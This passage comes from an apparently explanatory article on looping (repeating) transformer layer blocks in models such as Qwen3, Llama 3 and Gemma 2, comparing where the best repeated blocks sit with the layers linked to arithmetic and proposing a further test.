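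Other uses of that time may be better. The unlooped Qwen3-14B is faster than the more compute-intensive looped model and more accurate on MATH-500, though not on GSM8K. A small amount of training can also replace the loop. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 92.0% on GSM8K with one loop and 88.7% without it. After training on 33 million tokens, the two versions scored within a point of each other.

### The best block and the arithmetic layers

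Chen and colleagues describe a block's position by its centre, which is the average of its first and last layer numbers divided by the total number of layers. In seven of the nine models they compared, the best block was centred between 0.45 and 0.60. Sukthanker and Cameron found similar positions in Qwen3 models without using benchmark answers, with the best centres averaging 0.47 across 26 searches.

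On the same scale, numbers arrive at 0.47 and 0.50 in Llama-3-8B, and the adder in Llama-3.1-8B is at 0.56. A block from layer 15 to layer 18 would be centred at 0.52 and include both steps. Chen and colleagues chose their blocks using general tests, however, so their results don't show that looping works best in the middle because arithmetic happens there. Their main search also considered only centres between 0.40 and 0.70, and in a wider scan of Qwen3-4B, 13 of the 16 blocks they tried brought some gain.

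The match is also poor in other models:

| Model | Layers associated with arithmetic | Best blocks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B models | 0.47–0.56 (numbers arrive, then the model adds them) | About 0.40–0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.67 or later (numbers arrive at layer 28 of 42) | About 0.40–0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.17, 0.64 and 0.97 (worst layers to remove on GSM8K) | Centres at 0.44 and 0.47 |

Lys and colleagues found the best blocks for Llama and Gemma by searching on WinoGrande. In Gemma 2 9B, such a block would end before the numbers reach the last token, so repeating it couldn't repeat the addition. With the loop, the model's GSM8K accuracy rose only from 68.46% to 68.52%. That fits the idea that a loop must include the adder to improve arithmetic, but the same loop also did little on the other tests.

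Sukthanker and Cameron tested location more thoroughly in Qwen3-8B by moving a seven-layer loop through the network. The model stopped working when the loop started anywhere in the first seven layers. Starting at layers 8 to 16 helped, and starting later made no difference or did harm. Every loop that broke the model included layer 6, one of the three layers whose removal most reduces GSM8K performance. The best two loops, over layers 13 to 19 and 14 to 20, included none of the three. So in this model, the layers that matter most for GSM8K are not the best ones to repeat.

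The preference for middle layers isn't universal either. In the base versions of Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, the search favoured roughly the first eight layers, and it predicted that loops starting at layers 13 to 20 would do harm. Yet Ng's best blocks in Qwen3.5-27B are around the middle. The two studies differ in model size and scoring method, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

Training can also make the choice of block less important. After Sukthanker and Cameron trained Qwen3-8B with the loop in place, looping the carefully chosen block was no longer clearly better on GSM8K or MATH-500 than looping blocks elsewhere or using a random arrangement that took the same compute.

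Llama-3.1-8B would allow a more direct test. Researchers could repeat layer 18, layers 15 to 18, or blocks of the same sizes elsewhere, and compare accuracy on new one-step and two-step sums. If a single adder makes the effect of looping predictable, loops that contain the adder should improve sums more than other loops do, and should improve unrelated tasks little. If repeating layers 15 to 18 helped much more on two-step sums than repeating layer 18 alone, that would suggest that the model needs to fetch numbers again before it can reuse its adder.
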